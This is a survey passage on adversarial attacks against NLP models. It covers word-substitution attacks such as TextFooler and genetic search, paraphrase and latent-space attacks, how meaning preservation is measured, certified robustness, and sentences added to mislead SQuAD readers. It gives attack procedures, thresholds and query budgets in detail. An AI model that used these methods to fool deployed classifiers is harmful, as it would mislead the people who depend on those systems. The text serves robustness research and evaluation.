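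Alzantot and colleagues tried adversarial training by generating 1,000 adversarial examples from the IMDB training set, adding them to it and training a new model from scratch. The model classified nearly all of the added examples correctly but was no harder to attack on the test set. They attributed this to the diversity of the examples the attack produced. Their version of the defence was also weak, because it added 1,000 fixed examples to 25,000 ordinary reviews instead of generating new attacks on the model as it trained. A later defence did much better by treating replacements as perturbations of the word vectors. *Towards Robustness Against Natural Language Word Substitutions* (2021) tested it on BERT, a 2018 language model that researchers commonly adapted to classification. Under genetic attacks on IMDB, the defence raised BERT's accuracy from 16.4% to 70.2%.

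### Success rates depend on the rules for replacement

The genetic attack's cutoff of 0.5 applies to each replacement separately. *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (2019) pointed out that the attack can replace the same word several times, so its meaning can drift. After three replacements, the word may lie up to 1.5 from the original. The later paper based its own rules on the same neighbour lists but used the original text to determine the allowed words for each position.

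Ebrahimi and colleagues set much stricter rules when they used HotFlip, their gradient method for ranking edits, on whole words. The vectors for the original word and its replacement had to have a cosine similarity above 0.8, where 1 means that they point the same way. The replacement also had to be the same part of speech and could not be another form of the same word. Function words such as "the" could not be replaced. They attacked a convolutional network, which scans a text for short patterns of words, using single sentences from film reviews. Under these rules, HotFlip produced 41 adversarial examples with one or two replacements, 2% of the test sentences that the network had classified correctly.

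Several of the 41 examples were odd but instructive. In one, a reviewer scathingly called "Enigma" a good name for a film so obtuse. HotFlip changed "good" to "terrific", and the network's classification switched from negative to positive. The network seems to have added up the sentiment of single words without accounting for the sarcasm. Ebrahimi and colleagues concluded that such examples were too rare to pose much of a threat to a word-level model.

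The strictness of the rules may not be the only reason for the gap between 97% and 2%. The genetic attack could also change up to 20 words of a 100-word review, and it targeted a different kind of network. Two papers on later attacks allow a closer comparison, because both report results against word-level convolutional networks on film-review sentences of about 20 words.

*Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2019) introduced TextFooler, which became a standard attack for testing text classifiers. TextFooler first deletes each word in turn and ranks the words by how far the classifier's confidence falls. Starting with the most important word, it collects up to 50 neighbours with a cosine similarity above 0.7 in counter-fitted word vectors. It keeps those that are the same part of speech and leave the sentence similar enough to the original, as measured by a separate network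 that turns sentences into vectors. If any candidate changes the classifier's label, TextFooler picks the one that leaves the sentence most similar to the original. If none does, it inserts the candidate that lowers the confidence most and goes on to the next word. On IMDB, TextFooler cut BERT's accuracy from 90.9% to 13.6% by changing 6.1% of the words. Researchers who later audited TextFooler disputed whether its filters preserve meaning.

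The other paper, *Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text* (Singh, Brownlee and Elawady, 2026), returned to genetic search with an attack named GAversary. The attack hides a word and looks for replacements whose vectors fit the four words on either side. It has no rule about parts of speech or similarity to the original. The paper compared GAversary with two earlier attacks, BAE and A2T. BAE uses BERT to find words that fit the context, and A2T ranks words by gradient and takes replacements from counter-fitted vectors.

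The last column of the table gives the drop in accuracy as a share of the accuracy before the attack. For HotFlip, it gives the share of correctly classified sentences for which the attack found an adversarial example.

| Attack | Main rule for a replacement | Words changed | Correct answers overturned |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotFlip on words | Cosine above 0.8, same part of speech | One or two | 2% |
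| A2T | Close in counter-fitted vectors | 13.7% | 42% |
| BAE | Fits the context, according to BERT | 12.9% | 64% |
| GAversary | Fits the neighbouring words | 21.4% | 92% |
| TextFooler | Cosine above 0.7, same part of speech, similar sentence | 14.3% | 96% |

TextFooler's rules look almost as strict as HotFlip's, yet it overturned nearly every correct answer by changing about three words per sentence. The networks and test sentences differed, so the table cannot isolate the effect of any one rule, but it does show that an attack with many filters can still be strong. The exact threshold, the set of vectors it applies to and the number of words the attacker may change all matter. Jin and colleagues noted that a lower threshold or a longer list of neighbours would produce more candidates and less similar sentences.

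Rules about context can allow changes of meaning that a person would spot at once. One review sentence in the 2026 study lists passion, melodrama, sorrow, laughter and tears. BAE replaced "melodrama" with "shame", "sorrow" with "humor" and "tears" with "greed", all of which fit the sentence well. GAversary changed the "figures" in a real-life story to "numerals" and sometimes replaced "the" with "per". All the attacks changed proper names, for example replacing Melbourne with other Australian cities. Singh and colleagues did not ask people to label the altered texts, so some of the overturned answers may have been correct for the new meaning.

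Singh and colleagues also found that GAversary's effect depended on the subject of the text. It cut BERT's accuracy on film reviews from 84.2% to 19.5%, but on AG's News only from 95.1% to 73.2%. Seven years earlier, TextFooler had cut BERT's accuracy on AG's News to 12.5%, though it changed 22.0% of the words, compared with GAversary's 12.3%. GAversary is therefore not obviously stronger, and Singh and colleagues did not test it against TextFooler. They also attacked no model design newer than BERT, so these figures are weak evidence about current language models.

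### Rewriting whole sentences

Replacing single words does not change a sentence's structure. In 2017 and 2018, three groups of researchers allowed the whole sentence to change, and each needed a different way to preserve its meaning.

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018), in *Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Rules for Debugging NLP Models*, used machine translation. They translated a sentence x into Portuguese and French and back again, which gave a list of paraphrases x′ with a probability for each. These probabilities aren't comparable between sentences, because a sentence with many good paraphrases has to share the probability among them. They therefore divided by the probability of getting the original sentence back:

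S(x, x′) = min(1, P(x′ | x) / P(x | x))

The researchers counted a paraphrase as equivalent if S was at least 0.0008, a threshold they set using crowd workers' judgments. An equivalent paraphrase that changed a correct answer was an adversarial example.

Ribeiro and colleagues then turned individual cases into search-and-replace rules. A system that answers questions about pictures answered "pink" when they asked "What color is the tray?" and "green" when they spelled the word "colour". Across the whole validation set, this rule made 2.2% of the correct answers wrong. In a reading comprehension system, adding a second question mark did the same to 3%. To choose a short list of rules, they dropped any that, by their score, kept the meaning less than 90% of the time, then repeatedly added the rule that exposed the most errors not yet covered.

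Their main test compared these rules with those of 26 people trained in machine learning or language processing, who wrote up to ten rules of their own for each task. The experts' rules overturned 3.0% of the correct answers about pictures and 3.3% of those in sentiment analysis. The automatic rules overturned 14.2% and 10.9%, counting only rules that the same experts had accepted as preserving meaning. The experts accepted an average of 17.3 out of 20 proposed rules for sentiment but only 8.7 for questions about pictures. The rejected rules included replacing "on" with "in", as in "What is on the background?", which changes the meaning of the question in other contexts.

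Because the rules were general, they were also easy to train against. Ribeiro and colleagues applied the accepted rules to the training data and retrained both models. On validation items rewritten with those rules, the error rate fell from 12.6% to 1.4% for questions about pictures and from 12.6% to 3.4% for sentiment, with little change in accuracy on ordinary items. They were looking for bugs that ordinary users would trigger unintentionally, for example by typing "colour", so they had no interest in hiding the edits.

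Translating back and forth mostly swaps words and keeps the sentence structure. To change the structure, Iyyer, Wieting and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Example Generation with Syntactically Controlled Paraphrase Networks*, trained a network on more than 50 million sentence pairs made by translating Czech text into English. They parsed both sentences in each pair and trained the network to turn one into the other, given the second sentence's structure. The trained network takes a sentence and a template, which is the top two levels of a parse tree. With the template "prepositional phrase, comma, noun phrase, verb phrase", it turned "there is no pleasure in watching a child suffer" into "in watching the child suffer, there is no pleasure". A sentiment classifier that had labelled the original correctly mislabelled the paraphrase.

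Iyyer and colleagues tried ten templates on each sentence and counted the sentence as broken if any paraphrase changed a correct answer. They broke 41.8% of the sentences in a sentiment dataset, while ten ordinary back-translations broke 20.2%. On SICK, a set of entailment pairs, the figures were 33.8% and 20.4%. Crowd workers who labelled a sample of the adversarial paraphrases agreed with the original label about 77% of the time on both datasets. A substantial minority of the apparent errors may therefore have been invalid, e.g. because the paraphrase had lost a clause that carried the sentiment. Training on such paraphrases reduced the share of broken sentences to 31.4% on the sentiment dataset and 19.8% on SICK without hurting ordinary accuracy, but the test used the same templates as the training.

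Zhao, Dua and Singh (2017), in *Generating Natural Adversarial Examples*, found a way to make small continuous changes to a sentence after all. They trained a generator G, a network that turns a list of 100 numbers into a sentence, and an inverter I, which turns a sentence back into such a list. The space of these lists is the latent space. Their adversarial example for a sentence x is the output of G at the point z that solves

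minimise ‖z − I(x)‖ subject to f(G(z)) ≠ f(x)

This is the minimising form from image attacks, except that it perturbs a point in the latent space instead of the input. The attack samples random points near I(x), uses the generator to turn each into a sentence, and widens the search until a sentence changes the classifier's prediction. It needs no gradient, so it works on black-box classifiers.

In one SNLI pair, the premise describes a man grilling and the hypothesis is "The man is walking his dog". The simplest of three classifiers correctly answered "contradiction", but switched to "entailment" when the hypothesis became "The man is walking by the dog". For the most accurate classifier, the nearest adversarial example the search found was "A man is winning a race". The average distance to the nearest adversarial example also rose with accuracy, from 0.12 for a classifier with 62.0% accuracy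 to 0.14 at 69.6% and 0.26 at 89.0%. Zhao and colleagues therefore proposed using this distance to compare classifiers without labelled data.

Zhao and colleagues acknowledged that they had assumed a sentence keeps its label when it moves only a short distance in the latent space, which is not guaranteed. In a pilot study with 20 sentence pairs, people judged 81% of the altered sentences similar to the originals when the target was the middle classifier, but only 58% when it was the most accurate one. The search had to move further from the original sentence to fool a better classifier, so there was less reason to expect that the original label still applied.

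## Measuring how far a text has been changed

For photographs, a small norm is a fair sign that a person would still give the same label. Text has no agreed equivalent, as Michel, Li and colleagues (2019) pointed out in *On Evaluation of Adversarial Perturbations for Sequence-to-Sequence Models*. Attacks and their evaluations have mostly relied on six measures:

| Measure | How it works | What it leaves out |
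|---|---|---|
| Edit distance | Counts the single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions | What the characters mean |
| Share of words changed | Divides the number of changed words by the length of the text | Which words changed, and into what |
| Word-vector distance | Compares the vectors of the old and new word | The rest of the sentence |
| Sentence-encoder similarity | Turns each text into one vector and takes the cosine of the angle between the two | Small edits that reverse the meaning |
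| Perplexity | Measures how improbable a language model finds the altered text, per token | The original text |
| Human judgement | Asks people to label the altered text or compare it with the original | Nothing in principle, but it is slow and depends on the question asked |

### One sentence, four edits

Suppose a film review contains the sentence "I would not recommend this film to anyone". Here are four ways to alter it:

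| Edit | Edit distance | Words changed | Same verdict? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "recommend" becomes "recomend" | 1 | 1 of 8 | Yes |
| "not" becomes "now" | 1 | 1 of 8 | No |
| "not" is missing | 4 | 1 of 8 | No |
| "film" becomes "movie" | 5 | 1 of 8 | Yes |

By edit distance, the harmless synonym is the largest change of the four. Any limit that allows it also allows both reversals, and even a limit of one character allows "not" to become "now". The share of words changed is 12.5% for all four. Perplexity does not help either, since "I would recommend this film to anyone" is an ordinary sentence, and a limit on perplexity is more likely to reject the typo. Word vectors can compare "film" with "movie", but a deleted "not" has no replacement to compare it with.

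Sentence encoders, which look more promising because they take in the whole sentence, can fail in the same way. In an example from *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026), a long sentence about research grants that "may be available" had a cosine similarity of 0.96 with the same sentence after "very well" was added. Negating one of the two sentences raised the similarity to 0.98. *Semantic Adapter for Universal Text Embeddings* (2025) traces such failures partly to the usual definition of semantic similarity, which is mainly about topic and ignores negation.

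*Similarity Gates Approve Reversals* (2026) offers a further explanation. People negate a sentence by adding or swapping a word but restate it by replacing many, so a reversal usually shares more words with the original than an honest paraphrase does. On one small test set, with eight pairs of each kind, cosine similarity ranked reversals above paraphrases in every case. The paper warns that this does not show that embeddings cannot represent negation at all, because such tests confuse differences in meaning with differences in wording. A fair test would also include paraphrases that share most of their words and contradictions that share few. This is a good defence of embeddings in general, but it is less useful for filtering attacks, since most word-level attacks keep nearly all of the original wording.

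### Judging both ends of a translation

Michel and colleagues studied attacks on machine translation, where the output is a sentence too and its meaning also has to be compared with something. They proposed that an attack should preserve the meaning of the source and destroy the meaning of the translation. Let s be the similarity between the original source and the altered one, on a scale from 0 to 1. Let q be the similarity between the system's translation and a human reference before the attack, and q′ the same similarity afterwards. The attack's success is then

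S = s + (q − q′) / q

where the second term counts as zero if the translation did not get worse. If S is above 1, the attack did more damage to the output than to the input. Replacing "adversarial" with "friendly" in "he's very adversarial" may change the translation completely, but it should score badly because s ought to be low.

The formula still needs a similarity score. Michel and colleagues had people rate 900 pairs of French sentences from 0 (completely different or meaningless) to 5 (the same meaning, and both well formed), then checked which automatic score correlated best with the ratings. The best was chrF, which measures the overlap of short character sequences, with a correlation of 0.59. METEOR, which also counts synonyms as matches, reached 0.44, and BLEU, which counts only exact word matches, reached 0.42. None of these correlations is high. In one of their examples, an attack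 misspelled "Juillet" and the translation lost the word "July", but its chrF score did not fall.

They then compared three attacks that each changed three words. On a French-to-English recurrent network, swapping letters inside words gave an average S of 1.10. Replacing words without restriction gave just under 1, and replacing them with one of the ten nearest words in the network's embedding space gave 0.93. Part of the letter swaps' lead may come from the scoring method, because chrF gives credit for every character left in place, and its correlation with human ratings was lowest for these edits (0.38).

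Preserving the meaning also mattered for defence. When Michel and colleagues trained the network only on sources with swapped letters, the damage from letter swaps fell from 23.6% to 15.7%, with almost no loss on clean text. Training on unrestricted replacements worsened translations of clean text and left the network slightly more vulnerable to letter swaps. This makes sense because such training teaches the network to give the old translation for a sentence that now means something else.

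### What people made of published attacks

Zang, Qi and colleagues (2019), in *Word-level Textual Adversarial Attacking as Combinatorial Optimization*, presented a new attack on text classifiers that replaced words with others a dictionary describes using the same basic units of meaning. It fooled a recurrent network on every film review they tried. They also asked annotators to label single sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. The annotators agreed with the official label for 90.0% of the original sentences, but for only 65.5% to 74.5% of the altered ones, depending on the attack and the classifier.

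Zang and colleagues also loosened the limits on the genetic attack of Alzantot and colleagues, which searches for combinations of synonyms. Against BERT, its success rate on these sentences rose from 66.2% to 83.5%, while the share of valid examples fell from 74.5% to 56.5%. Guessing between the two possible labels would give 50%. Much of the attack's apparent gain came from sentences that no longer clearly had their original label.

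The best-known audit, *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020), lists four constraints that an attack's designers might promise to respect: preserving the meaning, keeping the grammar correct, staying close to the original in characters, and not looking suspicious to a reader. Which ones matter depends on the attacker. A plagiarist, for example, needs correct grammar.

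Morris and colleagues tested the genetic attack and TextFooler, which replaces the most important words first. They asked people whether they agreed, on a scale from 1 to 5, that the changes preserved the meaning. Earlier studies had often asked how similar two texts were, but Morris and colleagues objected that readers may call two texts similar because only a few words differ. They set the threshold for preserving meaning at 4 ("agree"), and TextFooler averaged 3.28 and the genetic attack 2.70. In one case, TextFooler had turned a "riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" into a "baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike". A grammar checker found that 50% of TextFooler's texts and 32% of the genetic attack's had more errors than the originals. People could tell TextFooler's sentences from real ones 69.2% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

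Morris and colleagues then enforced the constraints. They used human ratings to choose new thresholds, 0.9 for the cosine similarity between the old and new word and 0.98 for that between the two texts, and rejected any replacement that introduced a grammatical error. The search method stayed the same. The table shows the results against BERT:

| Dataset | Meaning rating, before → after | Attack success, before → after |
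|---|---|---|
| IMDB film reviews | 3.41 → 4.06 | 85.0% → 13.9% |
| Yelp reviews | 3.05 → 3.94 | 93.2% → 5.3% |
| Film-review sentences | 3.37 → 4.18 | 86.6% → 10.6% |
| SNLI sentence pairs | not rated | 94.5% → 7.2% |
| MNLI sentence pairs | not rated | 95.1% → 14.8% |

The threshold on word vectors accounted for most of the drop in the success rate. Removing it raised the rate to between 53% and 87%, whereas removing the grammar check added less than two percentage points. The audit also corrected TextFooler's report of higher success rates than the genetic attack. Under the same rules, the genetic attack did slightly better, with 95.0% against 91.1% under the loose rules and 12.0% against 10.6% under the strict ones. The choice of rules changed the success rate by about 80 percentage points, and the choice of search method changed it by at most four. The genetic attack also needed more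 than 40 times as many queries as TextFooler.

A threshold of 0.98 also rules out many real synonyms, and preserving the whole meaning is a stricter requirement than preserving the label, so it would be wrong to conclude that 80% of the earlier adversarial examples were invalid. In a larger study, *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2023), 378 people assessed texts from nine word-level attacks on sentiment classifiers. They gave TextFooler's texts the correct label 85.9% of the time, not significantly less than the 88.8% for unaltered texts, but rated how well the texts preserved the original meaning at only 2.47 out of 4. So TextFooler mostly produced valid examples for this task, even if its synonyms were poor.

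BAE and CLARE, which use a language model to find words that fit the context, did worse, with people giving the correct label only 55.4% of the time. Over all nine attacks, the figure was 71.9%. *Elephant in the Room* (2020) had similarly found that most of the attacks it evaluated fooled their classifiers but often failed to preserve the original label and produced unnatural text.

Dyrmishi and colleagues also found no correlation between the number of changed words and validity, which is strong evidence against using the share of words changed as a budget, at least for short texts and sentiment. Heavily altered texts were less clear and more suspicious, so the count tracks those qualities, but not whether a person would still give the same label. Automatic grammar checks were also unreliable. People reported new errors in 40.6% of the altered texts, while the checker Morris and colleagues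 had used found errors in only 17.7%.

### Proofs for a fixed list of synonyms

The best argument for keeping formal budgets for text is that they make proofs possible. In *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues gave every word in a text a fixed list of allowed substitutes and let the attacker replace any or all of the words. A typical film review then has about 10³¹ altered versions, far too many to try one by one. Jia and colleagues showed how to cover all of them with a single calculation, called interval bound propagation.

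The calculation replaces each number in the network with an interval that is certain to contain it. Take a toy classifier that represents each word by two numbers, adds the words up to get h₁ and h₂, and calls a text positive if 2h₁ − h₂ is above zero. The text is "good film", and the numbers are invented:

| Word and allowed substitutes | First number | Interval | Second number | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
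| good, great, decent | 1.0, 1.2, 0.6 | 0.6 to 1.2 | 0.2, 0.4, 0.1 | 0.1 to 0.4 |
| film, movie | 0.1, 0.2 | 0.1 to 0.2 | 0.3, 0.1 | 0.1 to 0.3 |

Adding the intervals puts h₁ between 0.7 and 1.4, and h₂ between 0.2 and 0.7. The score is lowest when h₁ is smallest and h₂ is largest, which gives 2 × 0.7 − 0.7 = 0.7. This is above zero, so the classifier is certain to label all six versions of the text positive. The true minimum is 1.0, for "decent film". The bound is lower because the intervals also allow combinations that no real word has, such as 0.6 with 0.4. A bound below zero would have been inconclusive, since the classifier might still have labelled every version correctly.

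In a real network, the same reasoning applies layer by layer. When the network multiplies two uncertain numbers, the result must lie between the smallest and largest of the four products of their endpoints. The intervals tend to widen with each layer, so an ordinary network can almost never be certified. Jia and colleagues therefore trained their networks to reduce a mixture of the ordinary loss and the upper bound on the worst-case loss. They also let training adjust the word vectors so that the substitutes for a word fit into a smaller box. Without this step, they could certify at most 52.2% of their development reviews.

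The best network on IMDB was proved to classify 74.2% of the test reviews correctly under every allowed combination of substitutions. The genetic attack left its accuracy at 75.0%. Its true accuracy under the worst allowed attack must lie between these two figures, so a better search could lower it by less than one percentage point. The same type of network scored 7.9% under attack after ordinary training and 35.2% after training with randomly substituted words. The greater robustness came with a fall in accuracy on unaltered reviews, from 89% to 81%. Certifying 1,000 reviews took five seconds, compared with more than three hours for the genetic attack.

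The proof does not cover typos, inserted or deleted words, or paraphrases. Nor does it show that the listed substitutes mean the same as the original word. The lists came largely from the genetic attack, which did poorly in the audit by Morris and colleagues. Small differences in meaning add up quickly from one substitute to the next. When Jia and colleagues merged all words linked in this way, 19,122 of the 50,000 vocabulary words ended up in one group, including "good", "bad", "excellent" and "terrible". If a listed substitute changes a text's correct label, a certified classifier is guaranteed to get the altered text wrong, just as certified image classifiers were wrong about digits that had been redrawn within the norm ball.

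Later work extended certificates to larger models. Ye, Gong and Liu (2020), in *SAFER*, combined a classifier's answers on many randomly substituted copies of a text and used the statistics of those answers to bound the effect of any allowed substitution. This needs only queries to the model, so it also worked for BERT. *Quantifying Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (2022) examined what share of the allowed versions of a text cause an error. Adversarial examples existed for almost every text but were rare among its versions. For about 91% of the texts, a random combination of substitutes left the answer correct with a probability above 0.9. Ordinary variation in wording is therefore much less of a concern than a deliberate attack.

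### Comparing models where they disagree

Golan, Siegelman and colleagues (2022) avoided the need for a distance measure in *Testing the limits of natural language models for predicting human language judgments*. They searched for pairs of sentences where one language model assigns a higher probability to the first sentence and another model to the second. At least one model must be wrong, whatever the sentences mean and however different they are. People decide which one after the search, so the search doesn't have to approximate human judgement.

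Golan and colleagues found some of these controversial pairs in a collection of Reddit comments. They made others by replacing words in natural eight-word sentences, making each sentence as improbable as possible under one model while keeping it at least as probable as the original under the other. For example, "Luke has a ton of experience with winning" became "Nothing has a world of excitement and joys". GPT-2 assigned the new sentence a much lower probability than the original, but another model, ELECTRA, did not. The researchers then asked 100 native English speakers which sentence in each pair they would be more likely to come across.

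On randomly paired Reddit sentences, nine models, from simple word-sequence counts to GPT-2, predicted people's choices about equally well. On the synthetic controversial pairs, GPT-2 did best and the simplest models did far worse than chance. But for every model, including GPT-2, people preferred the original sentences to altered versions that the model had rated at least as probable. This weakens the case for using perplexity as a check on attacks, because an attacker can make a sentence worse to a human reader without lowering the probability the model assigns it.

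The method cannot find errors that both models share, and it ranks models without measuring how much alteration each can withstand. Golan and colleagues tested it only on probability judgements, though they suggested extending the idea to sentiment classifiers. Newer models are not necessarily closer to people on such judgements. In *Language Models Largely Exhibit Human-like Constituent Ordering Preferences* (2025), GPT-2 and OLMo models matched human preferences between sentences better than Llama-3 and Mistral models did. Shared errors may also be becoming more common, and if models disagree less often, there are fewer controversial pairs to find. *Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers* (2026) measured how much models and readers agree on which sentences to pick out from a text. Agreement between two models rose from 0.056 for a pair from 2024 to 0.178 for a pair from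 2026, while two human readers agree at about 0.040.

### Language models as judges of meaning

Recent studies often use a language model to judge whether two texts mean the same thing. Tran (2026), in *perturber*, a toolkit of 68 ways to alter a prompt, combined such a judge with edit distance. The judge checks that the meaning has survived, and edit distance checks that the text has changed. Without the second check, a judge shown only near-identical texts could approve them all. Cosine similarity would have added little, because it correlated more strongly with the judge's verdicts (0.57) than edit distance did (−0.37).

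For edits designed to preserve meaning, the judge found the same meaning in 67% of cases on average, compared with 15% for edits designed to change the content. It can evidently tell the two groups apart, but its individual verdicts are less convincing. For example, it accepted a rewrite of "What is the capital of France" that began "Why did the capital of France". Tran used only six source texts. Tran also does not believe one threshold can suit every kind of edit, because a typo and a paraphrase preserve meaning in different senses.

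Even when a language model scores how similar two texts are, someone has to choose the cutoff. In *From Insight to Exploit* (2025), one model writes adversarial sentences and another rates their similarity to the original from 1 to 10. A higher cutoff keeps the sentences closer to the original but makes the attack harder. Zang and colleagues found the same trade-off with word vectors.

Many researchers still do not check whether their changes preserve a text's meaning. *LFQA-HP-1M*, a 2026 study of how well language models evaluate long answers, describes TextFooler's replacements as synonyms that preserve the original meaning, six years after the audit by Morris and colleagues. *When Noise Fabricates Bias* (2026), which adds noise to texts before language models judge them for bias, is more careful and acknowledges that nobody verified that the original label still applies to each text.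 It assumes that the labels still apply because its rules change only spelling and punctuation and never add, remove or reorder content words.

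## Adding distracting sentences to reading comprehension passages

Most of the attacks on text described so far change words that the right answer may depend on, so someone has to check that the altered text still has the same meaning. In *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, Jia and Liang (2017) left the original text unchanged and added a whole sentence to it, without trying to keep the change small or hidden.

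They tested systems on SQuAD, a set of 107,785 questions about paragraphs from Wikipedia. For each question, the system has to find the stretch of words in the paragraph that answers it. The usual measure is the F1 score, which gives partial credit when the system's answer shares some words with the correct one. In 2017 the best system scored 84.7 out of 100 and people scored 91.2, so machines seemed close to reading as well as people do.

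One paragraph about the quarterback Peyton Manning mentions that John Elway won Super Bowl XXXIII at age 38. When asked which quarterback was 38 in Super Bowl XXXIII, a strong system called BiDAF correctly answered "John Elway". Jia and Liang then added "Quarterback Jeff Dean had jersey number 37 in Champ Bowl XXXIV" to the end of the paragraph, and BiDAF answered "Jeff Dean".

### Valid and close

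Let p be a paragraph, q a question, a its correct answer and f the system. Let v be the F1 score of the system's answer. An adversary A is any procedure that takes an example, and possibly the system too, and returns an altered example (p′, q′, a′). Then

accuracy = average of v(f(p, q), a) over the test set

adversarial accuracy = average of v(f(p′, q′), a′) over the test set, where (p′, q′, a′) = A(p, q, a, f)

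Jia and Liang set two requirements for adversarial accuracy to be meaningful. The altered example must be valid, meaning that a person would judge a′ the correct answer to the question q′ given the paragraph p′, and it must be "close" to the original. Their own attacks keep the question and the answer and only add a sentence s to the end of the paragraph, so p′ = p + s. Such an example is valid as long as s does not contradict the correct answer.

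They never define closeness. The sentence about Jeff Dean is more than 60 characters long, twice the largest budget that Gao and colleagues gave their misspelling attack. Closeness served as evidence of validity in images, but it can't here, because a sentence of the same length could just as easily state a different answer. It still keeps the comparison fair. If an adversary could swap in a harder paragraph and question, the examples would be valid, but a lower score on them would only show that they were harder. With p + s, the reader has all the original evidence in the original order, so any drop in the score comes from the added sentence.

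Jia and Liang put the distracting sentence at the end of the paragraph because readers expect the first sentence to introduce the topic, and a sentence added in the middle might separate a pronoun from the name it refers to. They call the choice somewhat arbitrary.

### Four ways to write the sentence

The main attack, AddSent, builds a sentence that resembles the question but is about something else. For the question "What ABC division handles domestic television distribution?", it works as follows:

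1. **Change the question.** AddSent replaces nouns and adjectives with antonyms from a dictionary, and names and numbers with the nearest word of the same part of speech in a table of word vectors. "ABC" becomes "NBC" and "domestic" becomes "foreign". If nothing can be replaced, the attack gives up and returns the original example.
2. **Invent an answer.** Jia and Liang sorted answers into 26 types and chose one fake answer for each. For this question, the fake answer is "Central Park".
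3. **Combine the two into a statement.** About 50 hand-written grammar rules turn the question and the fake answer into "The NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution."
4. **Have people repair it.** Five crowd workers each correct the sentence, and three others reject any version that is ungrammatical or contradicts the right answer.

This leaves up to five approved sentences. AddSent tries each one on the system and keeps the one that produces the worst answer, so the attacker needs only a few queries and the system's answers. AddOneSent picks one at random and needs no access to the system.

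AddAny ignores grammar and searches for any ten words that mislead the system. It starts with ten random common words and goes through the positions in random order. At each position, it tries 20 random common words and every word of the question, and keeps the one that lowers the expected F1 score most. The expected score is the average F1 score of all the answers the system considers, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose the system gives the correct answer a probability of 0.7 and a completely wrong one 0.3. The expected score is then 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1. If a new word lowers it to 0.6, the search has made progress even though the system's answer hasn't changed yet.

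The attacker therefore needs the model's probabilities as well as its answer, but not its gradient. For a ten-word question, the search tries 30 candidate words in each of ten positions, so each pass takes 300 queries. If three passes fail, AddAny adds four new random starts and makes three more passes over all five sequences, for a total of up to 5,400 queries. AddCommon runs the same search but leaves the question's words out of the candidates.

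### Systems fail where people rarely do

Jia and Liang ran all four attacks on two designs, BiDAF and Match-LSTM, using 1,000 questions. They tested each design as a single network and as an ensemble of several networks.

| Attack | Added text | Access needed | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | None | 75.7 |
| AddOneSent | A random approved sentence | None | 43.4 |
| AddSent | The worst of up to five approved sentences | A few answers | 31.3 |
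| AddCommon | Ten common words | Thousands of queries, with probabilities | 46.1 |
| AddAny | Ten words, including words from the question | Thousands of queries, with probabilities | 6.7 |

They also tried AddSent on twelve published systems that they had not used while developing it. Across all sixteen systems, the average score fell from 75.4 to 36.4. Systems that did better on ordinary questions did not do much better under attack. One fell from 81.1 to 39.4, and another from 69.3 to 37.8.

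The human score also fell under AddSent, from 92.6 to 79.5. However, AddSent keeps the worst result of up to five attempts, and people sometimes make random mistakes. If each group of workers gets 5% of questions wrong at random, at least one of five groups will get a given question wrong about 23% of the time, even with no added sentence. AddOneSent is the fairer test because it allows only one attempt per question. On that test, people scored 89.2, a loss of 3.4 points, while the sixteen systems averaged 46.6.

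When AddSent caused a system to change a right answer to a wrong one, the wrong answer came from the added sentence 96.6% of the time. For people the figure was 27.3%, so most of their errors had nothing to do with the distraction. Jia and Liang also read 100 of the sentences that had fooled the BiDAF ensemble and found only one that could pass as a real answer to the question. It could do so because AddSent had replaced "Muslim" with "Islamic". The word-replacement attacks had a far worse record, and some left barely half of their texts with the original label. Jia and Liang found no contradictions in 100 of AddAny's sequences, since these were gibberish.

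The systems seem to have taken their answers from the sentence that shared the most words with the question. When the sentence "Tanzania is curbing corruption" was added to a passage, one system answered "corruption" to the question "How does Kenya curb corruption?" The cases where the attack failed also fit this explanation. In 41.5% of the cases where the BiDAF ensemble kept its correct answer, four consecutive words of the question also appeared in the original paragraph, compared with 21.0% of the cases where it failed. The ensemble also did better on short questions, where changing one word removes much of the added sentence's resemblance to the question. Jia and Liang called this weakness overstability, because the systems treated sentences with different meanings as alike.

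If different systems rely on the same shortcut, a sentence that misleads one should mislead the others, and AddSent's sentences did transfer well. Sentences chosen to fool one of the four main systems lowered the others' scores to between 31.6 and 40.3, further than random approved sentences did on average. AddAny's word sequences transferred less well. Those built against the single Match-LSTM network cut its score to 7.6 but left the other systems' scores between 54.1 and 60.9.

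### What retraining taught the model

Jia and Liang then tried to remove the weakness through training. Running the full attack on every training question would have cost too much, so they ran only the first three steps of AddSent and added the unrepaired sentences to the training data. They trained one BiDAF network on the enlarged data and another on the original data.

| Test | Ordinary training | With AddSent sentences |
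|---|---|---|
| Original questions | 75.8 | 75.1 |
| AddSent | 34.8 | 70.4 |
| AddSent, sentence moved to the front and new fake answers | 34.3 | 39.2 |

The training barely reduced accuracy on ordinary questions, but most of the improvement in the second row disappears in the third. In training, every distracting sentence had come at the end of the paragraph, and its answer had come from the same short list, with "Jeff Dean" for any person. The network could do well by ignoring the last sentence and rejecting those answers, and it had apparently learned little else. In the third row, the distracting sentence came first and gave "Charles Babbage" as the answer. Because the position and the names changed together, the test does not show which shortcut mattered more.

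Parikh, Sai and colleagues (2019), in *Frustratingly Poor Performance of Reading Comprehension Models on Non-adversarial Examples*, reversed Jia and Liang's experiment, using the same code to append a sentence that stated the correct answer. They tested five systems on RACE, a set of multiple-choice questions from English exams in which guessing would score 25%, and the largest gain was from 43.3% to 44.9%. Systems had readily used an added sentence on SQuAD but hardly used one on RACE, perhaps because many RACE questions require inference and the systems had never learned to find the answer by matching words. Training on the helpful sentences raised accuracy on such easy examples to between 95% and 99%, but accuracy on ordinary RACE questions fell almost to chance, since the systems had again learned where to look for the answer instead of how to read the passage.

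### Irrelevant sentences in maths problems

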